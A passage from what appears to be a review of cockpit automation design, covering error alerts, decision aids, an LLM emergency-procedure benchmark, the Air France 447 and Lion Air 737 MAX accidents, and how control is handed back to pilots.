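| Question | A message asks the pilot to confirm the cleared altitude | The pilot may confirm the error out of habit |
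| Critique | A message gives the selected and cleared altitudes and points out the difference | The pilot may accept a wrong correction |
| Block | The system rejects the entry | It can stop a correct action |

A silent display suits harmless or uncertain errors because the pilot can easily ignore it. For the same reason, it is a poor choice for anything urgent. The pilot of the A320 at Bangalore already had a display of the automation's mode but wasn't watching it closely.

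A question fits the expert captains' practice, but it works between people partly because the person asking can watch the other's face and follow up. If a machine displays the same question every time, the pilot will probably give the same answer every time. A critique requires less thought from the pilot and gives a reason the pilot can check. In the altitude example, the critique should therefore show both numbers, so that a pilot who received a later clearance can see that the machine's information is out of date.

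Blocking a pilot's action is safest when the action is wrong whatever the pilot intends. For example, many aircraft prevent the crew from retracting the landing gear while the wheels are on the ground. Blocking would be much riskier for errors that depend on the pilot's intention. In the invented example, a monitor that blocked everything it flagged would stop 49 correct actions for every 18 errors.

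Telling pilots that something is wrong may also not be enough. Nikolic and Sarter (2007), who examined how operators diagnose and recover from errors, argue that operators need support with both steps as well as with detection. A pilot similarly complained that the AdaptiveCoPilot guidance system showed what to do next, but not which earlier step to go back to.

### Looking for error awareness in the brain

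A monitor could avoid many unnecessary alerts if it could detect whether the pilot had already noticed the error. In *Brain signatures of error awareness during cognitive tasks*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) looked for a brain signal of this awareness in 78 volunteers on the ground and nine pilots tested both on the ground and in flight. Participants saw the names of colours in coloured letters and pressed one of two keys according to a set of rules. After each response, they rated it as right, wrong or uncertain, while electrodes recorded their brain activity.

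The volunteers made an average of 196 errors that they recognised, 48 that they were unsure about and 17 that they believed were correct. A brain response immediately after the key press did not differ between these three kinds of error. A later response, 400 to 500 milliseconds after the key press, was largest for errors that people recognised. The pilots showed the same pattern.

In principle, a monitor could stay quiet when this later signal appears. But the researchers found the signal by averaging over many errors, and a cockpit system would have to recognise it after one. The comparison also depends on a small number of unnoticed errors, since people usually know when they have pressed the wrong key in a simple game. A pilot who has misunderstood a forecast may press the keys correctly and have no sense of error, so the signal would be absent.

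Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020), in *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, studied single events in a more realistic setting. They recorded the brain activity of 24 aircrew, mostly military pilots. Each participant first counted the rare, relevant tones in a series, so that software could learn that person's brain response to a relevant sound. Each then flew a simulated business jet alone, receiving instructions from air traffic control and several alerts. One alert, for an electrical fault, appeared four times and vanished after five seconds each time.

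A computer model of correct behaviour matched the pilots' responses 72% of the time. Adding the brain data raised this to 87%, a useful gain, though the model was still wrong about roughly one response in eight. The model also traced whether pilots had processed an alert, not whether they knew they had made an error. For example, a pilot can take a fuel warning seriously and then close the wrong valve.

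### When a better brain reading came with more errors

*AdaptiveCoPilot* tested whether a system that responds to such signals improves performance. Eight pilots worked through a nine-part preflight checklist in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter. Sensors on the forehead used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Software used these readings to estimate whether each pilot's working memory, attention and perception were underloaded, overloaded or at a suitable level.

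A language model then chose how to guide the pilot. An overloaded pilot might see only a ghostly hand pointing at the next control, while an underloaded pilot might also get speech, text and more detail. Each pilot tried the adaptive guidance, a version that chose the form of guidance at random, and the checklist alone. Even with the checklist alone, a sound alerted pilots to their errors and a separate display helped pilots correct them.

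The odds that a pilot's working memory was at a suitable level were about twice as high with adaptive guidance as with the checklist alone. Attention did not differ. Perception readings were better with adaptive guidance than with the checklist, but better still with random guidance. The researchers found that the language model confused attention problems with perception problems, which may explain some of these results.

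Pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist alone than with adaptive guidance (p = 0.023). The paper's abstract says that adaptive guidance reduced completion times, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). The researchers suggest that the guidance made pilots complacent. If so, their memory load may have been suitable only because they were thinking less about the task.

The experiment tested only eight pilots on a ground checklist, so it can't show whether adaptive guidance would cause errors in flight. The brain results are also less certain than they look, because they probably rest on thousands of readings from the same few people, and some recordings from two pilots were unusable. Still, designers can't treat a good workload reading as proof of good performance.

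The system also flagged errors that had not happened, at a rate of about 5%. The researchers left these false alarms out of the error counts, which is fair when comparing the pilots, but in a real cockpit pilots would have to deal with every one.

### Feedback after the flight

Pilots' own opinions would not have revealed this problem, because those who used the adaptive guidance liked it, and one called it "incredibly helpful" for correcting mistakes. Pilots can also misremember how they flew, as the captain of Flight 1549 did with his gliding speed. People seem to judge their own performance quite well on a single key press but less well over minutes of complicated work, so a debriefing needs some record besides the pilot's memory.

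Callantine proposed using CATS for this. Airlines can already search flight data for aircraft that came in too fast or strayed from an assigned altitude. CATS could also find procedural errors that caused no such deviation, like the premature switch presses on the 757, which nobody would otherwise report. Instructors could then recreate the situation in a simulator for other pilots to fly. CATS processed the flight data at least 12 times faster than real time, so an airline could analyse a long flight in under an hour.

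The proposal has a practical advantage over alerts in flight, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an instructor's time and can't distract a pilot during an approach. However, airlines would have to define in much more detail how they want pilots to fly, and pilots would have to trust them with the results. Pilots trust the US reporting system partly because it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. If pilots expected to be punished for errors the software found, they might start flying to satisfy the software.

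Human instructors also miss opportunities to give feedback. Thomas and Petrilli cite an earlier study by Thomas of training on airline flights, in which instructors had difficulty detecting errors and often did not discuss them afterwards. Some of the captains Thomas and Petrilli interviewed deliberately made errors during training to check that the other pilot was watching.

Neelam Naikar and Alyson Saunders, also writing in the proceedings edited by Johnson, would take this further. They describe a military instructor who secretly selects the wrong weapons mode and, if the pilot doesn't notice, usually points it out before the attack. Naikar and Saunders would leave the error in place, at least in a simulator, so that the pilot learns to recognise its consequences and practises recovering from them. They call their first applications of this approach encouraging. The approach makes particular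 sense for mistakes, because pilots usually discover those from their effects.

Feedback can also come too early. One instructor in the Australian interviews described a trainee who wrote down each error on his flight plan as he flew, so he could study them later. The instructor thought that dwelling on the last error was causing the next one. A machine that recorded harmless errors and saved them for the debriefing would let a pilot like him learn from them without having to write them down in flight.

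## Choosing and presenting information about the situation

Saving a harmless error for the debriefing is a decision about what a pilot should see and when. Designers make the same decision about faults, weather and procedures. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart as the aircraft climbed out of Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts about hydraulics, brakes, fuel, flight controls and other systems. The monitoring system often listed actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly out of balance. The pilots could plan the landing only after they put the list aside and worked out what still functioned.

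Three years earlier, the crew of an American Airlines MD-82 leaving St. Louis had too little information. A light showed that an engine's starter valve was open, but the pilots weren't sure what the light meant and did not open the checklist for it. Moments later the fire alarm sounded and surprised the first officer, who hadn't expected a stuck valve to lead to a fire. Both crews could see the state of individual parts, but had to work out for themselves what it meant for the flight.

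### From the sensor to the pilot

To supply contextual information, a system has to combine data from several sources, judge what matters for the current phase of flight and task, rank it by urgency, show it and eventually remove it. Icing shows why combining the data is hard. Ice makes an aircraft slower and easier to stall, but most icing sensors detect the ice and not its effect on the aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) points out that the thickness of the ice is a poor guide to that effect, because its shape and position also matter. In the paper's survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 who replied said they mainly detect ice by looking for it. Only about 6% of the pilots who received the survey answered it, so the exact percentage means little. Looking for ice doesn't work well at night, or for the tailplane (the small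 wing at the rear).

Bragg and colleagues proposed combining the ice sensors with measurements of how the aircraft is flying. If the aircraft needs more power than usual to hold its speed, ice may be the cause, but other things can have the same effect. In their simulations, a microburst (a violent downdraught) changed the aircraft's speed much faster than ice did, so software could tell the two apart. Long waves of rising and sinking air were harder to distinguish from ice. Adding sensors helps identify the cause only if their readings differ between the possible causes.

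The importance of a fact also depends on what the aircraft is doing. In another simulation, ice built up for five minutes at constant engine power. The angle at which the wing met the air increased by 1.2 degrees in straight flight and by 1.6 degrees in a holding turn. The larger increase brought the aircraft closer to a stall. A system that warns at a fixed amount of ice would treat both cases alike.

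The next choice is whether to push information to pilots or let them call it up. Mosier and colleagues suggest pushing changes such as worsening weather. Fixed facts, such as runway length, can usually wait until a pilot asks. For urgent changes, Bragg and colleagues chose a strip of light across the pilot's forward view, which can extend to surround the affected instrument. They also report a simulator study with 24 pilots in which vibration against the skin was a promising way to signal the onset, location and severity of icing, since pilots are already using their eyes for other tasks.

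Designers also need rules for removing information. If an alert disappears as soon as a value returns to its limit, it may flicker on and off, so designers can set a different limit for removing it. For example, a fuel imbalance alert could appear at 1,000 kg and stay until the imbalance fell below 800 kg. An alert that stays on long after the problem has gone is also dangerous, because pilots learn that a lit warning may not indicate a current problem. A completed action should disappear from the list unless something has undone it. Removing completed actions this way would have saved the Qantas crew some work.

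### How ALARMS weighs hazards and time

NASA funded a project called ALARMS to build much of this sequence into one system. *ALARMS* (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012) starts with a table of 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 hazards. Each entry gives the most urgent alert that a subsystem can issue about a hazard. For instance, the ground proximity system can issue a warning about dangerous weather but only an advisory about a system failure. The alert level sets how soon someone must deal with the hazard.

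| Alert level | Time frame |
|---|---|
| Directive | Under 10 seconds |
| Warning | 10 to 15 seconds |
| Caution | Under 40 seconds |
| Advisory | Not critical |

ALARMS then estimates which hazards are really present, using a Bayesian network, a model that works backwards from evidence to its probable causes. One alert can have several causes, and the network combines them with a rule called noisy-or:

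P(alert) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Each p is the chance that one of the hazards present would trigger the alert by itself. If a system failure would trigger an ice-protection alert half the time and bad weather would do so 40% of the time, the chance of an alert when both are present is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%.

A second alerting system can greatly change how likely it is that an alert reflects a real deviation. Suppose an aircraft is off its assigned altitude 1% of the time, and two systems each alert in 90% of those cases and in 5% of the others. With only one system fitted, an alert means the chance of a real deviation is about 15%. With both fitted, the chance is about 77% if both alert and about 2% if only one does. These figures assume that the systems make their errors independently. If both take their altitude from the same faulty sensor, the second alert adds no evidence of a deviation.

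The last part of ALARMS, a planner, decides how to share the response between the pilot and the automation. It uses a time-dependent Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions whose duration is uncertain and whose rewards depend on when they finish. The state is the alert level of every hazard. An action assigns each hazard a level of automation. At level 0 nobody deals with the hazard, at level 1 mostly the pilot does, and at higher levels the automation does more and the display is less intrusive. Actions that involve the pilot more earn higher rewards but are assumed to take longer, and there is no reward after a deadline.

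For one hazard with a fixed reward, the calculation is simple:

value of an action = reward × probability of finishing before the deadline

In an invented example, dealing with a hazard is worth 10 points if the pilot does it and 6 if the automation does. The pilot takes between 4 and 12 seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the automation never takes more than 3. With 12 seconds left, the pilot is certain to finish, so assigning the task to the pilot is worth 10 points. With 8 seconds left, the pilot has an even chance of finishing, so assigning it to the pilot is worth only 5 and the automation is the better choice. The automation becomes better once less than 8.8 seconds remain. If the pilot is busy landing and takes between 6 and 18 seconds, that threshold rises to 13.2 seconds.

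The planner behaved this way when Carlin and colleagues tested it on two hazards, bad weather and an altitude deviation, with a 20-second deadline. With only a weather advisory, it relied on the pilot until about five seconds before the deadline. When the weather reached caution level and there was also an altitude advisory, it first gave both hazards to the pilot, then moved the altitude deviation to the automation as time ran short. Raising the reward for the altitude deviation reversed that choice, and setting the phase of flight to landing made the planner switch earlier.

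ALARMS makes its assumptions explicit, so a designer can see why it chose an alert and change the weights. But some of the assumptions are doubtful, such as that any response it chooses eventually works. It also converts the probability of each hazard into a single alert level before planning, so the planner can't distinguish a fairly likely hazard from a certain one. Solving the two-hazard problem took 40.5 seconds, longer than any of the time limits for urgent alerts. Its designers therefore intended to calculate the plans in advance and look them up in flight. With 20 hazards at five possible levels each (the four alert levels and normal), there are about 95 trillion combinations, so they would have to leave most out.

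No pilots took part in the demonstration, and the response times came from assumed profiles of how pilots perform in each phase of flight. The policy might also confuse pilots in practice. As the deadline approaches, it can hand a hazard to the automation and make the display less prominent, just when a pilot may have started dealing with the hazard.

### Saying what is wrong or what to do

A system can present a hazard as status information, such as "ice on the tailplane", or as a command, such as "raise the flaps". A command saves the pilot from having to work out what to do about the problem. Mosier and colleagues report that researchers have generally favoured helping people find and understand information over choosing their actions for them.

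*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) describes the best-known test in aviation, an icing experiment with 27 commercial pilots in three groups of nine. One group had no decision aid, one had a status display showing where the ice was, and one had a command display showing how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that shook like a real aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. The researchers also varied when the ice appeared, how familiar the condition was and whether the autopilot was on.

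The information was right only 70% of the time. Confusing wing icing with tailplane icing is dangerous because the recoveries are nearly opposite. The pilot lowers the nose after a wing stall but pulls it up after a tailplane stall. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, give the stall rates for both displays together.

| Information given to the pilot | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
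| Inaccurate | 89% |

Accurate information reduced the stall rate from 30% to 18%, and inaccurate information raised it to 89%. If an aid is right 70% of the time, the average stall rate is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39%, which is worse than having no aid. On these figures, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. The true threshold may be higher, because pilots would probably trust a more reliable aid more and check it less when it was wrong.

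Inaccurate information was particularly harmful with the command display, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot who sees "ice on the tailplane" can compare that with how the aircraft feels before acting, but has less to compare when the display gives only an instruction. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues still support using commands when a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall, and prefer status displays when a wrong action would be very harmful or there is time to think. In an icing stall close to the ground, the pilot has to respond immediately and a wrong action would be very harmful, so this rule doesn't settle which display to use in the hardest cases.

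Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue without weighing other evidence, and it is a common cause of over-reliance. Pilots in this experiment showed the bias even though the aid was wrong often enough to give them repeated chances to learn caution. An aid that failed once a year would give them hardly any. The experiment also had far more icing than airline pilots normally meet, so its pilots were probably more prepared for it than a crew on an ordinary flight.

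### How an early suggestion narrows the search

People sometimes follow bad advice even after looking at the alternatives. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots think aloud while rerouting four simulated flights around storms. All the pilots could sketch routes on a map and see the fuel and time each route would need. Ten had only this sketching tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer automatically suggested a route at the start of each case.

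In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of a storm. Of the 20 who could get suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, which turned south again close to the storm. Of the other ten, who sketched routes without suggestions, only two took that route, and six stayed further north. Four of these ten sketched routes both north and south of the storm, which none of the other 20 did.

Layton and colleagues think "over-reliance" is too shallow an explanation for this. The sketching pilots drew the route one leg at a time, so they had to zoom in on the point where it could turn south. There they saw how close the storm would be, and wondered whether the forecast was right. The other pilots mostly looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. All the northern routes were reasonable in this case, but the sketching pilots had thought about an uncertainty that the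 others had missed.

Suggestions clearly helped in the second case. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with suggestions available, 19 took the more efficient northern route.

In the third case, the computer's automatic suggestion was misleading because the computer treated forecasts as certain. The suggested route ran east between two severe thunderstorms that might have grown together, and a route further west was better.

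| Tool | Explored more than one direction | Chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The pilots with automatic suggestions explored the most and still chose the poor route most often. Several of them worked out a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route, which they examined less critically. One pilot said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. This is worrying for designers who hope that looking at alternatives will keep pilots safe.

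Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, say that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, which appears to mean four pilots rather than one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The sketching tool also had failures. One pilot using it flew around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. In the fourth case, which had fewer possible routes, the tools made no clear difference.

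Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) later combined these results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* concludes that an early recommendation affects how people assess the situation as well as which option they choose. That would explain why exploring alternatives didn't protect the pilots, since they judged those alternatives from a starting point the computer had set.

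The pilots in these studies worked alone at a computer after about an hour and a half of training. On a real flight, a second pilot, a dispatcher or a controller might question the route. The crew would also be flying the aircraft, so they would have less attention for checking a suggestion.

### What pilots need to know about the tool

The storm suggestion was poor because the computer took forecasts literally, which the pilots could have known. Pilots mainly need to know what a tool covers, how uncertain its output is and how old its data are.

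Warning pilots during training about gaps in the data may not be enough. In the diversion experiment, most pilots who were given recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover despite such a warning. A line reading "traffic: no data" beside each airport would remind pilots of the gap as they choose. Pilots also have to understand the data they are shown. Layton and colleagues found that some of their pilots could not read the wind charts properly.

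An aid's overall reliability is a poor guide to how uncertain its advice is in a particular case. Suppose an icing aid is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 45% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and both are equally common. Its overall reliability is 70%, which is too low for familiar conditions and too high for unfamiliar ones. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* argues that pilots who know only the overall figure can't decide case by case whether to follow the advice. Bragg and colleagues included a continuously updated reliability display in their design for this reason. The display only works if the confidence it shows falls when the aid is likely to be wrong, which is hard to guarantee in conditions the aid's designers did not foresee.

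Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend graphs that stay on the screen for complex and uncertain situations, and simple numbers or pop-up alerts for predictable ones. They also advise showing current values beside past and expected ones. A fuel figure is more useful beside the amount the crew had planned to have at that point. These general guidelines are based on published research and feedback from 21 practitioners, not on tests with pilots.

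Old data can look exactly like new data. If a storm is moving at 30 knots and the radar picture is 12 minutes old, the storm is six nautical miles from where the map shows it. A pilot who plans to pass ten miles from the storm may pass only four miles from it. Some of the pilots rerouting around storms made the opposite mistake: they planned the first part of the flight using the forecast map, apparently without realising that it didn't show current weather. The time was on the screen, but Layton and colleagues concluded that it has to be much more prominent.

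### Assistants built on language models

Language models make it easier to combine information from very different sources. *LeRAAT*, the assistant that gave diversion advice in a simulated A320neo, activates when the aircraft issues a warning or caution, or when the pilot asks a question. It then sends the flight and weather data to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, along with the ten passages from aircraft manuals and regulations that best match the situation. These passages ground the answer in the right documents, but the software cuts the manuals into short pieces, so a long checklist may come back incomplete.

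In one of the two test scenarios, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The assistant advised the pilot to land because more systems might fail if the flight continued. The Qantas crew's alerts lacked this kind of context. However, the advice is also a command, so it carries the risks found in the icing experiment.

All three professional pilots who tried the assistant wanted to speak to it instead of typing. They also wanted more information about runway directions and official notices, such as those about closed runways. The published evaluation includes no comparison flights without the assistant and no trials with wrong advice, so it can't show whether pilots would notice a mistake.

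*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models make mistakes in emergency procedures. Its 73 tasks are based on the handbooks of two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. They include restarting an engine, extending stuck landing gear and dealing with an electrical fire. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, reading instruments and setting switches in a simulated cockpit while an imaginary captain flies.

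A run succeeds only if every required setting and outcome is in place at the end and the model never broke any of the task's safety rules. For example, a run fails if the model opens the cabin vents while a fire is still burning, even if it closes them later. Yuan and colleagues ran each task three times with each of 12 models. The table shows the four best models and the weakest.

| Model | Successful runs | Runs without a safety violation | Tasks completed in all three runs |
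|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

Two thirds of the failed runs achieved the most important results, such as restarting the engine, but left something else undone. In a closer look at 557 failures by four models, the most common problem was inconsistency. Without giving a reason, the model skipped a step that it had carried out in another run of the same scenario, or undid a correct setting. So a pilot who had seen the assistant handle an emergency perfectly in training couldn't count on it to do so again.

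In 39% of those failures, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. In one electrical fire, deepseek-v4-pro treated the standby battery's connection as normal and left it connected, so the fire kept burning. The warning stayed on, but the model wrote that it "might just stay lit until we reset things", then opened the vents and restored the power. Pilots could make the same mistake if they were used to warnings that stay on after a problem has ended.

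Such reasons could easily persuade a pilot, since they are sensible as general knowledge and wrong only for the particular aircraft. Better models also had a smaller advantage over weaker ones in scenarios where several models shared a mistaken reason. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs on those scenarios and 80% on a comparison set.

The models had to work without the handbook or a way to look up checklists. An assistant that retrieves procedures, as *LeRAAT* does, might avoid many of the mistaken reasons, though perhaps not the unexplained omissions. Newer models may also do better. A real assistant would probably advise a pilot instead of setting the switches itself, so some of its errors would never affect the aircraft.

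The benchmark did not include humans, so it is unknown how many of the assistant's errors a pilot would miss. A pilot might notice that the battery was still connected, or might stop reading the checklist because the assistant seemed to know it. Yuan and colleagues plan to release the recordings of every run. Researchers could present the failed runs to pilots as advice and count how many of the missing steps they catch, with and without the checklist in front of them.

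## Handling failures and handing control back to the pilot

A checklist for an electrical fire comes fairly late in the response to a failure. By then, the fault has been detected and perhaps contained, and the autopilot or a pilot is keeping the aircraft steady. The crew still has to find out which systems are lost and which still work, decide what to do and, if the autopilot has disconnected, fly by hand.

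### From detecting a fault to handing over control

Detecting a failure early gives pilots more time to handle it. Computers often detect a faulty sensor by comparing it with others. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. At one point the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. A computer can tell from two such readings that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which. With a third sensor also reading −3, it could have rejected the left reading by majority vote. Voting fails when one cause affects several sensors at once, as ice did on Air France Flight 447.

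After detecting a fault, the machine can isolate it, for example by ignoring a sensor or shutting off a pump. Containing the fault gives the crew fewer problems to solve, which protects their time margin. But if the pilots don't learn what the machine has disconnected, they can't foresee how the aircraft will behave without it.

Keeping the aircraft stable gives the crew time to think, but it can weaken self-monitoring by hiding a growing fault, as Amalberti warned.

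The crew then needs to know what is lost and what still works, since they will have to plan the rest of the flight around the working systems. Evidence that instruments disagree helps pilots monitor themselves by giving them a reason to doubt what they see. *Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) describes how the crew of a West Air Sweden jet lost this evidence while cruising at night. A sensor failed, and the captain's display showed the nose rising rapidly when it wasn't. The display briefly showed that the two pilots' instruments disagreed, but removed that message to reduce clutter once the false angle passed a limit. It also showed a command to push the nose down. The captain followed it, and the aircraft hit the ground less than two minutes later.

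Proposed steps shorten the crew's response, but they can weaken self-monitoring, because a wrong instruction is hard to catch, as in the icing experiment.

Transferring control uses up the time margin left by the earlier steps. Suppose an aircraft will leave safe flight 10 seconds after the autopilot disconnects, and the crew needs 20 seconds to understand the fault and respond. If the autopilot hands over immediately, the crew is 10 seconds short. If it keeps flying for another 15 seconds while the crew prepares, they have 5 seconds to spare.

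### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were flying the Airbus A330. The times below come from the official French investigation, the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
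|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying takes control and raises the nose |
| 11 | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 | He reads out the fault messages in no clear order |
| 31 | The left display shows a valid airspeed again |
| 46 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 97 | The captain returns |
| About 100 | The stall warning stops, though the aircraft is still stalled |
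| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

All 228 people on board died. The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent and stopped relying on them, so the first two steps worked. But the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the stall protection all stopped working within seconds of each other, and the pilots had to fly the aircraft while working out what was wrong. In the first minute, the aircraft climbed so steeply that it lost the speed it needed to stay in the air.

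The fault screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but showed no procedure for unreliable airspeed. All three pilots had practised that failure in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. The BEA concluded that the crew never connected the missing airspeed readings with the procedure. Ranaudo (2019), in *Startled*, adds that the pilot flying had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, which he had to do while working out what had failed.

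Other signals made the diagnosis harder. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. One pilot pressed a lit button that cancelled a different caution, possibly to stop the noise. The button that would have silenced the alert was beside it, but unlit.

The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that shows a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then came back in a different mode, now guiding the aircraft into a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to switch the flight director off, but nobody did, and the pilot flying probably followed the bars. The BEA thinks he may also have feared flying too fast. Both are inferences from the recordings, which can't show what he believed.

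The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the computers rejected all the airspeed readings, while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Pilots check their own actions partly by watching the effects, so the warning could make the correct action seem like a mistake.

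The other pilot also made things worse when he tried to help. He switched his colleague's display to another airspeed source just as the original source was about to recover, so the wrong speed stayed on the screen longer. A message showing which source had recovered might have prevented this.

### The 737 MAX accidents

The automation on Air France 447 stopped flying the aircraft, whereas on the 737 MAX it kept acting on false data. Boeing had added software called MCAS to improve how the 737 MAX handled at high angles of attack. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too high, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. On Flight 610 it used the left sensor, which engineers had replaced the day before. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation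 test had not revealed the error.

| Minutes and seconds after the first stall warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's control column starts shaking to warn of a stall |
| 0:09 | The first officer reports that the airspeeds disagree |
| 0:37 | He reports that the altitudes disagree |
| 1:02 | The captain asks for the memorised actions for unreliable airspeed and gets no reply |
| 1:58 | The flaps are up, and the stabiliser pushes the nose down for about ten seconds |
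| 3:30 | The captain asks for the airspeed checklist |
| 4:42 | The first officer, who has had trouble finding it, starts to read it |
| 4:52 | The flaps are up again, and repeated MCAS activations begin |

The crew had alerts about airspeed, altitude and the feel of the controls, and the column shook for most of the flight. None of these alerts identified the faulty sensor. The aircraft also lacked the alert that shows when the two angle sensors disagree. The captain reasonably asked for the airspeed checklist, but the crew needed the one for a runaway stabiliser.

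After the first dive, the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, point out that keeping them extended would have prevented MCAS from reactivating, and that the flight could have landed safely. But the flaps were retracted again, and the voice recording contains no discussion of why.

In the next four minutes and 11 seconds, the investigators' timeline lists 17 MCAS activations, roughly one every 16 seconds. The captain countered them with a thumb switch that raised the nose. The controller gave the crew five new headings during this time, although they had reported a flight control problem. Barshi and colleagues count 21 activations before the captain asked the first officer to take control. The captain had never mentioned how much he was using the switch. The first officer didn't use it enough, and the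 aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

That handover was between two people, but it failed for the same reason that handovers from automation fail. The captain was compensating for the fault so well that his colleague had little sign of how serious it was.

Pulling back on the column didn't stop MCAS. If the autopilot wrongly pushes a 737's nose down, pulling back cuts off the motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling back. A pilot who didn't know which system was moving the stabiliser would find that pulling back stopped it only some of the time. The flight manual and the training did not mention MCAS.

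AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed guidance from the US regulator in assuming that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. The first activation of the automatic trim system (MCAS) on Flight 610 moved the stabiliser setting by 2.3 units in ten seconds, so a pilot who responded in three would have had only about 0.7 units to correct. But Boeing had not examined repeated false activations, which the crew had to correct while also dealing with the other alerts.

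The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same fault. They landed safely after stopping MCAS by switching off the electric trim. Mohrmann notes that they took minutes to stop it, far longer than Boeing had assumed. They reported some of the faults, but not the shaking column or their use of the trim switches, so the next crew could not anticipate the problem.

Knowing about MCAS might have helped the Lion Air crew, but it did not prevent a second accident. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar false angle-of-attack reading, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots supposedly knew about MCAS and how to disable it, but according to Mohrmann, they repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot instead of responding to the alerts.

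The KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. Bellamy (2019) reports that its 89 findings also included problems with training, fault reporting and oversight. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* describes Boeing's redesign, which lets MCAS activate only if both sensors agree. If they agree on a wrong reading, MCAS activates only once, and a pilot can overpower it with the control column. These changes limit the effect of a false reading on the aircraft, but when the sensors disagree, the crew still has to work out which side's instruments to trust.

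### Measuring how much control is left

Autopilots generally disconnect when they can no longer compensate for a problem, which may be the worst time for a pilot to take over. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) proposes monitoring how close the controls are to their limits. An aircraft can hold its altitude perfectly while the autopilot uses nearly all the available elevator, the surface that raises and lowers the nose. Another small disturbance would then be more than the autopilot could correct.

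Capacity for manoeuvre is the control that remains in reserve. At any moment, the reserve of one control surface is:

c(t) = 1 − |u(t)| / u_max

Here u(t) is how far the surface has moved and u_max is its limit. If an elevator can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is using 15, then c is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25. At 20 degrees, c is zero. An aircraft has several control surfaces, so the calculation uses the one with the smallest reserve.

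To score a whole flight, Eraslan and colleagues combine the reserves from the moment of the fault, t_a, to the end, T:

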